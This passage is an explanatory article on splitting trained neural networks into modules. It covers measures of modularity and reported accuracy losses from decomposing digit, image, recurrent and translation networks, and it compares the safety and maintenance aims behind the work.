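# Refactoring neural networks into modules: effects on safety and accuracy

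## What does it mean to refactor a neural network into modules, and what would make it safer?

Refactoring a program means changing its internal structure while keeping what it does the same. A neural network is also a program, in that it turns inputs into outputs, but nobody wrote it line by line. Training set the thousands or billions of numbers that together produce its behaviour. Since about 2020, software engineers have tried to refactor trained networks into modules, parts that each do an identifiable job and that people can run, study or replace separately. AI safety researchers want something similar for their own reasons. Both groups hope that a network divided into modules will be easier to trust.

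### Refactoring in software

The usual definition of refactoring comes from the programmer Martin Fowler. In *Definition Of Refactoring*, Fowler (2004) describes a change to a program's internal structure that makes the program easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". Fowler makes the change in small steps and tests frequently to catch mistakes. As Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian explain in *ReLESS*, a framework for judging refactorings of systems that learn, the programmer runs the same tests on the old and new versions and compares the outputs. Any difference counts as a bug, and if there are none, running more tests gives more confidence that the behavior is unchanged.

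Splitting a program into modules is an older idea. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed three expected benefits: separate groups could work with little communication, someone could change one module drastically without changing the others, and people could study the system one module at a time. Parnas then showed how much depends on where the program is divided, using a small program that takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. If the programmer divides it by processing step, a change in how the program stores its lines forces changes in every module. If one module hides the storage format from the rest, the same change affects only that module. The two versions could still be identical once assembled and running, so the better division helps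 the people who have to change or understand the program but doesn't affect what the program does.

### A network that reads digits

Handwritten digits are the standard teaching example for neural networks, which learn from examples, because rules for recognizing digits are so hard to write. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, points out that reasonable-sounding rules like "a 9 has a loop at the top" run into too many exceptions as soon as a programmer tries to make them precise.

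The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the textbook's version, the output is σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that reads digits, the last layer has one neuron per digit. Its ten outputs are the class scores, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. Training means repeatedly running labelled images through the network and adjusting the weights slightly so that the right digit scores higher. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images kept out of training.

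Even a tiny network has many weights. The smallest digit-recognition network in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2020) has one layer of 49 neurons between the 784 input pixels and the output scores. That makes 38,906 weights, and nobody can tell what any one of them is for by looking at it.

Suppose someone splits this classifier into ten modules, one per digit. Each module receives the whole image and outputs yes or no, so the module for 5 separates 5s from everything else. All ten run on every image. If exactly one module outputs yes, its digit is the answer. If several do, or none, the answer is the digit whose module gives the highest probability. These are called class-wise modules, and the ten running together are called a composed model. Pan and Rajan made theirs by altering and deleting weights in the trained network, without retraining it.

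### Why "the same behaviour" becomes "close enough"

The programmer's strict standard doesn't carry over to networks, because they have no full specification. For a network that reads digits, nobody has written down what counts as a 5. The original and refactored versions can only be checked against labelled images, which are a small sample of all the images the network could be given. If the two versions disagree about a scrawl that might be a 5 or a 6, there may be no right answer, whereas with an ordinary program someone can usually work out which version is wrong from what the program should do.

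A second difficulty is that training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so running the same training code twice produces two networks that disagree on some images. If an engineer refactors the training code and the network's answers change, the cause may be the refactoring or chance. Jia and colleagues discuss a remedy that records the random choices and replays them so that the two runs match. This slows training (for one model the average time rose from 7.08 hours to 14.98), and they warn that a network trained this way may perform less well on new data.

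Splitting a network after training avoids that problem. This isn't refactoring in the strict sense, since it changes trained weights and not source code, but Jia and colleagues accept the term because better modularity is a classic goal of refactoring. The split can still change the network's answers. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that identical output on every possible input is unnecessary and typically impossible to establish, but that equal test accuracy is too weak a requirement. For example, Pan and Rajan's smallest digit-recognition network classified 94.91% of 10,000 test images correctly before the split and 94.90% after. That is a net loss of one image, but the percentages would be the same if the split had corrected 200 answers and spoiled 201.

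Anyone who refactors a network has to choose and state how much the result may differ from the original. Jia and colleagues say this tolerance should depend on how the system will be used. A system that must respond quickly may give up a little accuracy for speed, while a safety-critical one should give up as little as possible. They leave the size of the permitted difference as an open research question.

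### Three routes to a modular network

Decomposition splits a finished network into modules, as in the digit example. It fits the meaning of refactoring best because there is an original network, so one can put the same image through both versions and see whether the answers agree.

Modular training forms the parts while the network learns. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, add a term to the training objective that rewards the network for keeping its strong connections inside chosen groups of neurons. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which examples may change which weights. Applied to the digits, their method could let images of a 5 adjust only a block of weights set aside for 5s. Modular training has no original network to preserve, so the natural comparison is with another network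 that had ordinary training. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) uses this comparison to judge whether its modules are fit for reuse. But the two networks would differ somewhat by chance even without modules, so it isn't fair to require them to agree on every image.

A designer can also build the parts into the architecture. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to a few of many parallel subnetworks. In a pipeline, each network passes its results to the next. A bank's cheque reader, for example, might use one network to find the digits and another to identify them. These boundaries are easy to see on a diagram, but a reader may learn little from them about what each part does. Lee and colleagues class mixtures of experts as structural decomposition, because the division follows the architecture and guarantees little about behaviour. An expert inside a digit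 reader might end up handling slanted handwriting, or it might have no role that anyone could identify. This is less of a problem in a pipeline, because its designers choose each network's job.

Modules may also arise in networks that weren't designed to have them, and they can be hard to find. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, switching off the neurons that seemed to serve one task also damaged an unrelated task, which would normally count as proof that the network has no modules. But when they switched off particular weighted mixtures of many neurons' activity, they could impair either task and largely spare the other. Researchers can intervene on a module of this kind even though no list of neurons identifies it. The class-wise modules for digits are lists of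 weights to keep. If such a list fails to separate a network's functions cleanly, they may still be separable by other means.

### Why anyone expects modules to help

Software engineers want modules mainly because they would make networks easier to maintain. Pan and Rajan describe a digit reader that does well on every digit except 5. Today the engineer has to change the training images and retrain the whole network, which may make it worse at the other nine digits. With modules, the engineer could replace the module for 5 with a better one from another network. Modules could also be reused in new combinations. The modules for 0 and 1 make a reader of binary digits, and ten digit modules plus A and B from a letter-reading network make a reader for base 12. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a page from Rajan's laboratory, adds that reusing parts without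 retraining saves cost and energy. Lee and colleagues, more ambitiously, want modules in networks to have defined interfaces and contracts, which ordinary software has and networks currently lack. Contracts are stated promises about what each module will return. Together with the interfaces, they let an engineer check one module and rely on the result in the whole program.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, worry more about what a network may contain. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) want to understand a whole network by inspecting its modules one by one and combining what they learn. Cloud and colleagues object that developers train networks on inputs and outputs and neglect the mechanisms between them, even though these determine whether a network has harmful abilities and how its goals carry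 over to new situations.

In *Introduction - what is modularity, and why should we care?*, participants in the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, asked whether an agent's goals might sit in their own submodules, where people could modify them more easily. For lack of a better measure of modularity, they used one based on counting connections between groups of neurons, but noted that two strong connections can cancel each other out and carry no information. They also tried, mostly without success, to reproduce a 2005 experiment in which small networks became modular because the task kept switching between related goals.

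*Internal Interfaces Are a High Priority Interpretability Target* makes the most optimistic case for modules. It argues that specialised modules can cooperate only if they exchange messages in a stable format, so anyone who deciphers the format can read a large part of what the network computes and edit it with few side effects. A programmer who had spent five years reading the source code of the MySQL database replied that working software need not have clear modules. One of MySQL's central functions has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. It runs in almost every query and probably works quite correctly, but two decades of optimisation have left it tangled. This example is at least awkward for the post's premise that all software must consist of modules. Training a neural network is also a form of optimisation, and ordinary training objectives do not reward tidy structure.

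The engineers and the alignment researchers also want different modules. Someone who splits a digit reader knows the ten jobs in advance and has thousands of labelled images, but nobody has a comparable set of examples labelled "the system's goal". Success with digits is therefore only weak evidence that the more ambitious splitting the alignment researchers want will work.

### What "safer" could mean

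According to course notes at UNC, a software refactoring is "safe" if someone has proved that it preserves behaviour, but the result must still be tested. People who call a modular neural network safer usually mean something else, and they differ on what.

People who call a network safer may mean that it is more robust, so that a digit reader stays accurate when images are smudged, deliberately altered or unlike those it trained on. They may also mean interpretability, which is how far people can find out what the network computes and why. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) separates this from explainability, which describes the network's behaviour from outside, typically after the fact. Verifiability means that it may be possible to prove mathematically, for instance, that no change in brightness below a set limit turns a given 5 into a 6. If a network is easy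 to repair or remove parts from, one can fix or delete its recognition of 5s without affecting the other nine digits. The whole system is reliable if the bank pays the right amount, which also depends on the network that finds the digits, on speed, and on what happens when the reader's scores are nearly tied.

A perfect refactoring, in which the composed model gives the same answer as the original on every possible image, leaves robustness unchanged, because the model makes the same mistakes on smudged and tampered images. People may still find the composed model far easier to inspect or mend, just as Parnas's two programs could run identically and differ in how hard they were to change. A split that does make the network more robust has changed its behaviour, which may be very welcome but is no longer refactoring in the strict sense.

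Improving one aspect of interpretability does not necessarily improve another. Golechha and colleagues trained networks to keep their groups of neurons separate. They found that the circuits, the subnetworks responsible for particular computations, became smaller and so easier to search, but the groups were no more specialised by task than those in ordinary networks.

Repairing a model by replacing one module can make it worse at recognizing other digits, even if the new module is better when tested alone. Suppose the new module for 5 recognizes more 5s than the old one but also outputs a confident yes for certain 3s. In the composed model, it now outscores the module for 3 on those images, so accuracy on 3s falls. A proof about the module for 5 has the same limit, because it covers only that module's yes or no, while the final answer also depends on the nine other modules.

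## How is modularity in a neural network measured?

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a network's modularity. Some count the weights that two modules share, and others look at how strongly groups of neurons connect. Some remove part of the network and see which abilities suffer, while others look for separate functions in weighted mixtures of many neurons' activity. A network can be modular by one measure and not by another, so anyone who calls a network safer because it is modular has to say which kind of modularity they mean.

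### Shared weights and module size

The simplest measures treat each module as the set of weights it keeps from the original network. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between modules A and B as |A∩B| / |A∪B|, the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. If A contains weights 1 to 6 and B contains weights 4 to 9, they share three of nine weights, so the index is 0.33. Relative size is |A| / |S|, where S is the set of all weights in the original network. If that network had 12 weights, A and B would each have a relative size of 0.5.

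The overlap between modules is hard to interpret without their size. Two modules that each keep a random fraction p of the weights will have an overlap index of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.33 if they keep half and 0.82 if they keep 90%. Lee and colleagues accept a decomposition only if no two modules overlap by more than 0.5 and each is at least 30% smaller than the original. Their one fully successful split, of a language model that sorts texts into 14 topics, had half-size modules and a highest overlap of 0.36, which is within the limit but close to the 0.33 expected from two random halves. The threshold rules out near-copies, but passing it doesn't show that the modules are more separate than random ones.

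The index can also fail to show that one module lies entirely inside another. A module with weights 1 to 3 and another with weights 1 to 9 again score 0.33. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller module. This gives 1 for the nested pair and 0.5 for the modules for 5 and 6.

Whether a high or low score is good varies between papers. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) compares each module with the original model and counts a low index as success. If a module is just the original model with some weights deleted, this index is the module's size relative to the original. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) also treats high similarity to the original as a sign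 that the split has failed. But *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) compares modules with each other and counts a high index as an advantage, because modules that share weights make a smaller model when recombined.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, also use the index within modules. They study convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights called kernels across an image. For every pair of images in the same class, they use the index to compare the sets of kernels that the network uses for each image. The average is the module's cohesion. If every image of a 5 uses different kernels, cohesion is low and the module for 5 has to be large to cover them all. Their modules kept 14.58% of the kernels on average, compared with 56.76% for an earlier method.

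All of these measures are counts, so they treat every weight as equally important. Two modules might share only 1% of their weights, but every answer could depend on weights in that 1%.

### Connections between groups

Graph measures take account of where the weights are. Each neuron becomes a point, and each weight becomes a line between two points, with the weight's absolute value as its strength. In a modular network, most of the strength should lie within groups of neurons and little between them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up one fraction for each group X:

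n-cut = Σ (strength of the lines leaving X) / (strength of all line ends attached to X)

Suppose a network has two groups. The lines inside each group have a total strength of 9, and the lines between the groups have a total strength of 2. A line inside a group has both ends there, so it counts twice toward that group's total, which is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20. The n-cut is then 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.1, which is the chance that a line leads out of its group if you pick a group at random and then pick one of its line ends with probability proportional to strength.

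Newman's modularity, Q, compares the connection strength inside groups with what random wiring would produce. Each group contributes the share of total strength that lies inside it, minus the square of its share of all line ends, and Q is the sum of these contributions. In the example, each group contributes 9/20 − (20/40)² = 0.2, so Q = 0.4. A modular network has a high Q and a low n-cut.

Filan and colleagues measured modularity by the n-cut of 12 groups, which a standard clustering algorithm chose to keep the n-cut low. A low n-cut alone is weak evidence of modularity, because any uneven set of weights will clump to some extent. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network, repeating this 50 times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled versions, its clusters probably come from how training arranged the weights,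 since the shuffled versions contain the same weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports a stricter comparison for networks with most of their weights deleted. This comparison shuffles only the remaining weights, so the same neurons stay connected, and the trained networks were still more clustered.

Simple digit-reading networks scored as more modular than all their shuffled versions in every run when training did not penalise large weights. Small convolutional networks trained on the same digits without such a penalty never scored higher than all of theirs. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each scored as more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

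These results show only modest clustering. In the digit networks with the clearest effect, the average n-cut was 8.35, compared with 9.25 for the shuffled networks. Dividing by 12 gives the share of connection strength that leaves its group, which was about 70%, compared with 77% after shuffling. For ResNet-50, one of the photo classifiers, the n-cuts were 4.125 and 4.185. Such networks are more clustered than chance would explain, but separating their groups would mean cutting many strong connections.

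It is also unclear how well the clusters correspond to separate tasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks to look at two digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum. A network could do this by reading each digit separately before adding, and these networks stood out more from their shuffled versions than networks shown two copies of the same digit. But when they trained networks on a mix of digit images and pictures of lines to count, the n-cut was between the values for the two tasks alone, although they had expected it to be lower than both.

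Another weakness of the n-cut is that it can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In many networks, a neuron outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling everything that feeds into such a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it changes the line strengths but none of the network's answers. Filan and colleagues had to standardise the weights before training networks towards a low n-cut, so that rescaling could not lower it. They also found that some networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest, and they retrained those networks.

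### What fails when a part is removed

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters of this kind do anything distinctive. They disconnected one cluster in one layer and measured the fall in accuracy, which they call the cluster's importance. They then did the same to 19 random groups of equal size in that layer. To see whether a cluster serves particular classes, they computed the fall for each class and subtracted the smallest from the largest. This range should be wide for a class-wise module. For example, if removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on 5s, the most affected digit, and by 2 points on the least affected digit, the range is 38 points.

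The clusters were often important but rarely specific to one class. Hod and colleagues used a scale on which random groups of neurons score 0.98 and a higher score means that unusually many clusters stand out. The clusters in VGG-16, one of the photo classifiers that had scored better than their shuffled versions, scored 2.54 for importance and 0.49 for class range, so removing them tended to hurt the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. The neurons in a cluster did respond to shared visual features, since a single artificial image could strongly activate the whole cluster. Perhaps the clusters detect things like fur or curved edges that many classes need. A good graph score therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has a module for each class.

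Csordás and colleagues instead start with a function and search for the weights it needs. They freeze a trained network and give each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. They then adjust these probabilities on examples of one task, with a penalty for keeping weights, until the unnecessary weights drop out. The result is a mask that keeps only the weights needed for that task. Inverting the mask removes those weights and shows whether the rest of the network still works without them.

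The researchers tested whether networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when they repeat a function, as a modular network should. To test for reuse, they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, keeping the last two digits of each sum. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. The average results for a simple layered network were as follows.

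| Weights kept | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% |

Guessing among 100 possible answers would be right 1% of the time. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate places. In a companion test, one network had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at either end. Networks thus tended to separate different functions but not to reuse parts for identical ones. Fixing a fault in one copy of a routine would therefore leave the other unchanged.

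Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image classifiers that served a single class. When they removed the weights used only for airplanes, the network began to label airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues removed neurons rather than individual weights, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires because a neuron can carry signals for many classes even when each weight leading into it serves only one. They also searched directly for class-specific parts, whereas Hod and colleagues took clusters from the graph and then examined what each cluster did.

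Removal tests can miss parts that matter. If two parts can stand in for each other, removing only one leaves accuracy unchanged, so both look useless.

### Why the choice of coordinates matters

All the measures so far use lists of neurons or weights. Suppose a digit-reading network represents a, how strongly the image suggests a loop, and b, how far the handwriting slants. One neuron outputs a + b and another outputs a − b. Both neurons look entangled, and silencing either one damages the information about both a and b. But half the sum of the two outputs is a, and half their difference is b. If we set b to zero in these new coordinates and convert back, both neurons then output a.

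Saha and colleagues search for such coordinates with three kinds of transformation. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it works only if separate neurons already do separate jobs. An orthogonal transformation rotates the axes, which is enough for the loop and slant example. An invertible transformation may also stretch and skew the axes, within a limit. If the two neurons had carried a + b and b, putting a and b on separate axes would have required a skew, because their directions are 45 degrees apart and a rotation doesn't change the angle between them.

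A double dissociation index scores a result by how much accuracy falls when the part found for each task is removed in turn. It is the smaller of the two intended falls (on the task whose part was removed) minus the larger of the two unintended falls (on the other task), or zero if that difference is negative. For example, if removing part A lowers accuracy by 40 points on task A and 5 on task B, and removing part B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 10 on task A, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

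In the networks with 11 cognitive tasks, the main comparison was between the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and the task of reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In the version whose neurons had only positive outputs, the index was 0.59 neuron by neuron and 0.73 after a rotation. In the version that used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the index was 0.00 neuron by neuron. Reordering the neurons raised it to at most 0.08, a rotation to 0.37, and an invertible transformation to 0.47.

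The controls largely address the concern that a flexible enough transformation could find modules in any network. On a second task, judging either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned transformations scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for transformations fitted to shuffled answers. Pairs of cognitive tasks that share most of their computation never scored above about 0.05, even at the most favourable settings.

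The evidence from larger models is weaker. In Swin-Base, an image model, Saha and colleagues looked for separate parts for an image's content and its artistic style. After an invertible transformation, an image's nearest neighbours in the style part were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content part. Only reordering the neurons gave a ratio of 1.1. They found a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in language models. But they did not remove either part and check what the model could still do, so these tests show only that the information can be separated. That check matters because, in their motion and colour networks, a standard method found single directions that predicted the motion and colour signals well, yet removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

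### Matching the measure to the safety claim

In one case reported by Lee and colleagues, two measures disagreed sharply. A pruning method split their 14-topic classifier into modules whose combined answers differed from the original's on only about 1% of inputs near the decision boundary, but the highest overlap between modules was 0.994. The method had in effect produced near-copies of the same subnetwork, which are fine for reproducing the classifier's answers but useless for studying one topic at a time.

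Relative size is the natural measure for claims that a module will be quicker to inspect or verify, though a small module can still be hard to understand. Overlap suits claims about shared faults, because a faulty weight that two modules both keep is a fault in both. Overlap matters less for replacement, because each module in a composed model is a separate copy. An engineer can replace one module without changing the weights of the others, however much they overlap.

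To show that a dangerous ability can be removed without harming the rest of the network, researchers need to remove it and measure how much both that ability and the others decline. A poor result from testing individual neurons doesn't rule out the claim, and a good result doesn't confirm it if the network has learned the ability twice. Showing that a monitor can detect what a network is representing requires less evidence, because nothing has to be switched off.

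Unlike removal tests and learned transformations, the n-cut does not require examples of the function in question. This makes it an easy way to choose where to look first in a network whose functions nobody has listed, but it is weak evidence about what any cluster does.

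## How is a trained network cut into modules, and how much accuracy is lost?

To make a module for one class, Pan and Rajan strip the trained network down to the weights that the class uses, restore some of the weights that the other classes need, and merge the other classes' outputs into a single "no". They use simple networks in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Neurons in the hidden layers, between input and output, give zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. A neuron that gives zero for an image is called inactive on that image, and the method relies on finding which neurons are inactive on which images.

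### From a whole network to one module

Take a network that tells apart only 0, 1 and 2, with three hidden neurons. One reacts to loops, one to upright strokes and one to flat bases, and each passes its value straight to the score of one digit. (Real neurons are rarely this tidy.)

| Image | Loop neuron = score for 0 | Stroke neuron = score for 1 | Base neuron = score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
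| A 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| A 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

To make the module for the digit 0, Pan and Rajan run up to 1,000 training images of 0 through the network and set to zero the weights leading into any inactive neuron. They keep only the weights that are used consistently across these images, and they stop removing weights once fewer than 10% of those into the output layer remain. They call this step concern identification, because software engineers call a single job within a program a concern.

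Here the stroke and base neurons are inactive on 0s, so both are removed. A 1 then gets the scores 0.2, 0 and 0, and a 2 gets 0.5, 0 and 0, so the score for 0 is highest both times. The module identifies every digit as a 0 because it has lost the neurons that would give a 1 or a 2 a higher score than a faint trace of a loop gives 0. Pan and Rajan compare this to deleting a condition from a program, so that the code it guarded always runs.

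The second step, tangling identification, repairs this with negative examples. It runs images of the other digits through the original network and restores the weights of neurons that are active on them. A 1 activates the stroke neuron and a 2 activates the base neuron, so both are restored and the module can reject those digits again. In this tiny example, the module is now the whole network again. In a larger network, some weights stay deleted because their neurons are not consistently active on images of 0 and are never active on the sampled images of other digits.

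The last step, concern modularization, leaves the module for 0 with two outputs. The score for 0 becomes "yes", and the weights leading to the scores for 1 and 2 are averaged into "no". For the 1 in the table, yes scores 0.2 and no scores 1.5. Averaging weakens the "no". Suppose a badly written 2 gives 1.6 on the loop neuron and 2 on the base neuron. The full network outputs 2, but the module for 0 scores 1.6 for yes and 1.0 for no, so it outputs yes. The module for 2 also outputs yes, with 2 for yes and 0.8 for no. The two yes scores convert to probabilities of 65% and 77%, so the composed model goes with the module for 2 and is still correct.

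This result follows from simple algebra. If no weights are missing, the margin of yes over no in the module for class k is (n·s − S)/(n − 1), where s is the original score for class k, S is the sum of all the scores and n is the number of classes. Since n and S are the same for every module, the most confident module always belongs to the class that scored highest in the original network. Ten complete copies with two outputs each would therefore reproduce the original's answers exactly. Modules are meant to differ from the original, and accuracy is at risk only when they do.

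### Accuracy against overlap

Pan and Rajan tested 16 networks with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons. They trained each network on one of four collections of small images with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), the letters A to J (EMNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST). MNIST-3, for example, is the digit network with three hidden layers. The largest network has only about 46,000 weights.

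They tried six variants of the method, which differ mainly in how the modules regain the other classes. The results below are averages over the 16 networks, and overlap is the Jaccard index between modules.

| Variant | Mean accuracy | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 89.26% | – |
| 1,000 images of the module's class, one of each other class | 83.58% | 0.56 |
| Balanced images, with extra deletion of output weights tied to other classes | 45.11% | 0.56 |
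| Balanced images, restoring weights before stripping | 22.93% | 0.09 |
| Balanced images, restoring output weights only where they strongly support another class | 88.97% | 0.57 |
| As above, then averaging the other classes into one "no" | 88.94% | 0.55 |
| As above, but first merging neurons that serve only other classes | 89.25% | 0.55 |

The variant with the least overlap is close to useless. It first restores the weights for other classes, but the stripping step then deletes them, so most modules give a positive result for almost every input. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and 14 of the 16 networks scored between about 10% and 23%. The exceptions were MNIST-3 (96.27%) and EMNIST-3 (83.84%), where the deletion had failed to separate the modules and the overlap was still 0.45 and 0.54, respectively. So none of the 16 networks gave modules that were both accurate and nearly separate.

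Overlap doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On MNIST-1, two variants had almost the same overlap, 0.46 and 0.47, but one scored 9.79% and the other 94.91%. Accuracy also depends heavily on which weights the modules share. Very few negative examples can be enough to find those weights. With a single image of each other class, six of the 16 networks kept their accuracy to the last digit.

Pan and Rajan chose the last variant in the table, whose overlap ranges from 0.40 to 0.75. Nine networks lost no accuracy under it, and about a third of the weights in their modules were zero. Two modules that each kept a random two-thirds of the weights would overlap by about 0.5, and the overlap in these nine networks averaged 0.56. By this measure, the accurate modules were no more separate than random selections of the same size. They also take up more space, since ten modules that each keep two-thirds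 of the weights hold between six and seven times as many weights as the original network.

### The average loss of 0.01 points

For the chosen variant Pan and Rajan report an average loss of 0.01 percentage points and a median loss of zero. The median is a fair summary, since 13 of the 16 networks changed by no more than 0.16 points. The average is less informative, because it depends on three large changes that happen to cancel out:

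| Network | Before the split | After the split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-2 | 98.39% | 96.82% | −1.57 |
| MNIST-3 | 98.47% | 96.33% | −2.14 |
| EMNIST-4 | 91.88% | 95.33% | +3.45 |

Without EMNIST-4, the average loss is 0.24 points. The gain on EMNIST-4 is questionable. The same network scored 91.89% in the previous variant, and the last variant differs only in that it first merges neurons that serve only other classes. This merging changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points on the other three letter networks. On EMNIST-4 it would have had to correct about 275 of the 8,000 test images, and nothing in the method explains such a large effect.

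Splitting MNIST-3 into modules lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points, but more than doubled the number of digits it misread, from 153 to 367 out of 10,000 in the test set.

### Combining modules from different networks

Pan and Rajan also reused the modules in new combinations. They paired modules from the same four-layer network and compared each pair with a new network trained on just those two classes. Over all 180 pairs in the four collections, the modules were 0.03 points more accurate on average. They failed on at least one hard pair, T-shirts and shirts. There the modules were right 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance, while the new network was right 84.7% of the time.

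Pairs of modules from different collections did worse. The average accuracy loss was 5.36 points when a digit module was paired with a letter module, and 8.28 points when it was paired with a Japanese character module. The worst digit and letter pair, 3 and D, scored 54.8%, compared with 99.5% for a network trained on both. When Pan and Rajan added the modules for A and B to the ten digit modules, the resulting base-12 digit recognizer scored 83.40%, compared with 91.45% for a network trained for that task.

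Some loss is to be expected here. The negative examples for the 3 module were images of other digits, never a D, so nothing in the module was kept specifically to reject a D. The two modules also come from networks that were trained separately, so 90% confidence need not mean the same thing in both.

But this doesn't explain another pattern in their figures. Eight of the ten digits did worst when paired with the letter in the same position in its own collection, such as 3 with D (both fourth), 5 with F, 7 with H and 9 with J. Eight digits also did worst with the Japanese character in the same position. These pairs lost more than 20 points on average, while the rest lost roughly 3 points with letters and 7 with Japanese characters. Similar shapes can hardly be the reason, since a 7 doesn't look much like an H. Some of the loss may come from how the experiment labelled or combined the modules.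 If so, the method itself loses somewhat less accuracy than the averages suggest.

### Convolutional networks

The 2020 method doesn't work on convolutional networks, the usual choice for photographs. Their kernels apply the same few weights across the whole image, so deleting a weight that is unnecessary in one corner would delete it everywhere.

In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan therefore leave these weights unchanged and list the positions in each layer's output that are inactive for every training image of the module's class. The module sets the listed positions to zero. This is more cautious than the earlier rule, which kept a weight only if it was in consistent use. They then take positions off the list using an equal number of images from other classes. With 200 classes, for instance, they use 1,000 images of the module's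 own class and five of each other class. Finally, they work backwards from the output and remove neurons that contribute only to the module's "no" output.

They split nine networks of the ResNet family, with 20, 32 or 56 layers, that sort small photographs into 10, 100 or 200 classes. All nine lost accuracy, by 1.77 percentage points on average. The losses ranged from 0.1 points to 6.7 points, for a 10-class network that fell from 85.3% to 78.6%. The networks weren't strong to begin with. On the 200-class problem, the best network's top prediction was correct only 33.2% of the time.

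As with the digits, cutting more of the network lowered accuracy more. In a version without the backward step, the modules of one 200-class network had an index of 0.33 with the original, and accuracy fell from 31.8% to 21.0%. In the version that Pan and Rajan preferred, the modules stayed closer to the original, with an index of 0.72, which kept accuracy at 31.5%.

Combining modules from the 10-class and 100-class networks lowered accuracy by 12.06 points on average. Pan and Rajan reduced the loss to 7.63 points by giving each module images of its new partner's class as negative examples and adjusting it again. This supports the explanation that the modules had never learned what to reject. It also means that an engineer who wants to combine modules needs some training images from both sources, which weakens one of the main reasons to reuse modules.

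### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks process a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time, applying the same weights at every step and carrying a memory forward. Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues extended the method to these networks in *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, using 60 models that sort questions, flag toxic comments, label parts of speech or translate.

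They had to change the test for inactive neurons because neurons in these networks almost never output exactly zero. They instead remove a neuron if its average strength is lower on examples of the class than on other examples. They stop after removing 20% because they found that the modules deteriorate beyond that point.

In a recurrent network, a neuron may matter for verbs at the second word of a sentence but not at the fifth. One version of the method ignores this and makes a single set of cuts for all time steps. It lost 25.8 points of accuracy on average, and between 75 and 85 points on the networks that label parts of speech. The other version makes separate cuts for each step and lost 0.74 points, but each module needs its own copy of the recurrent weights for every step, so a module can be much larger than the network it came from.

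The headline loss of 0.6 points applies to the better version, whose modules keep most of the original network. Their index with the original is 0.82 or 0.83 on average. Imtiaz and colleagues describe the modules as significantly different from the original, but removing a fifth of the network is enough to give an index of about 0.8.

Reuse worked well within one kind of network, with an average loss of 0.58 points. In one test, researchers added Ukrainian to a system that translated English into French, German and Italian by attaching a module from another translation network. The combined system scored 31.94 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, compared with 32.12 for a network trained on all the languages. Translation suits modules unusually well because the user chooses the language, so the system doesn't have to work out which module's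 answer to use.

### Learning which weights to keep

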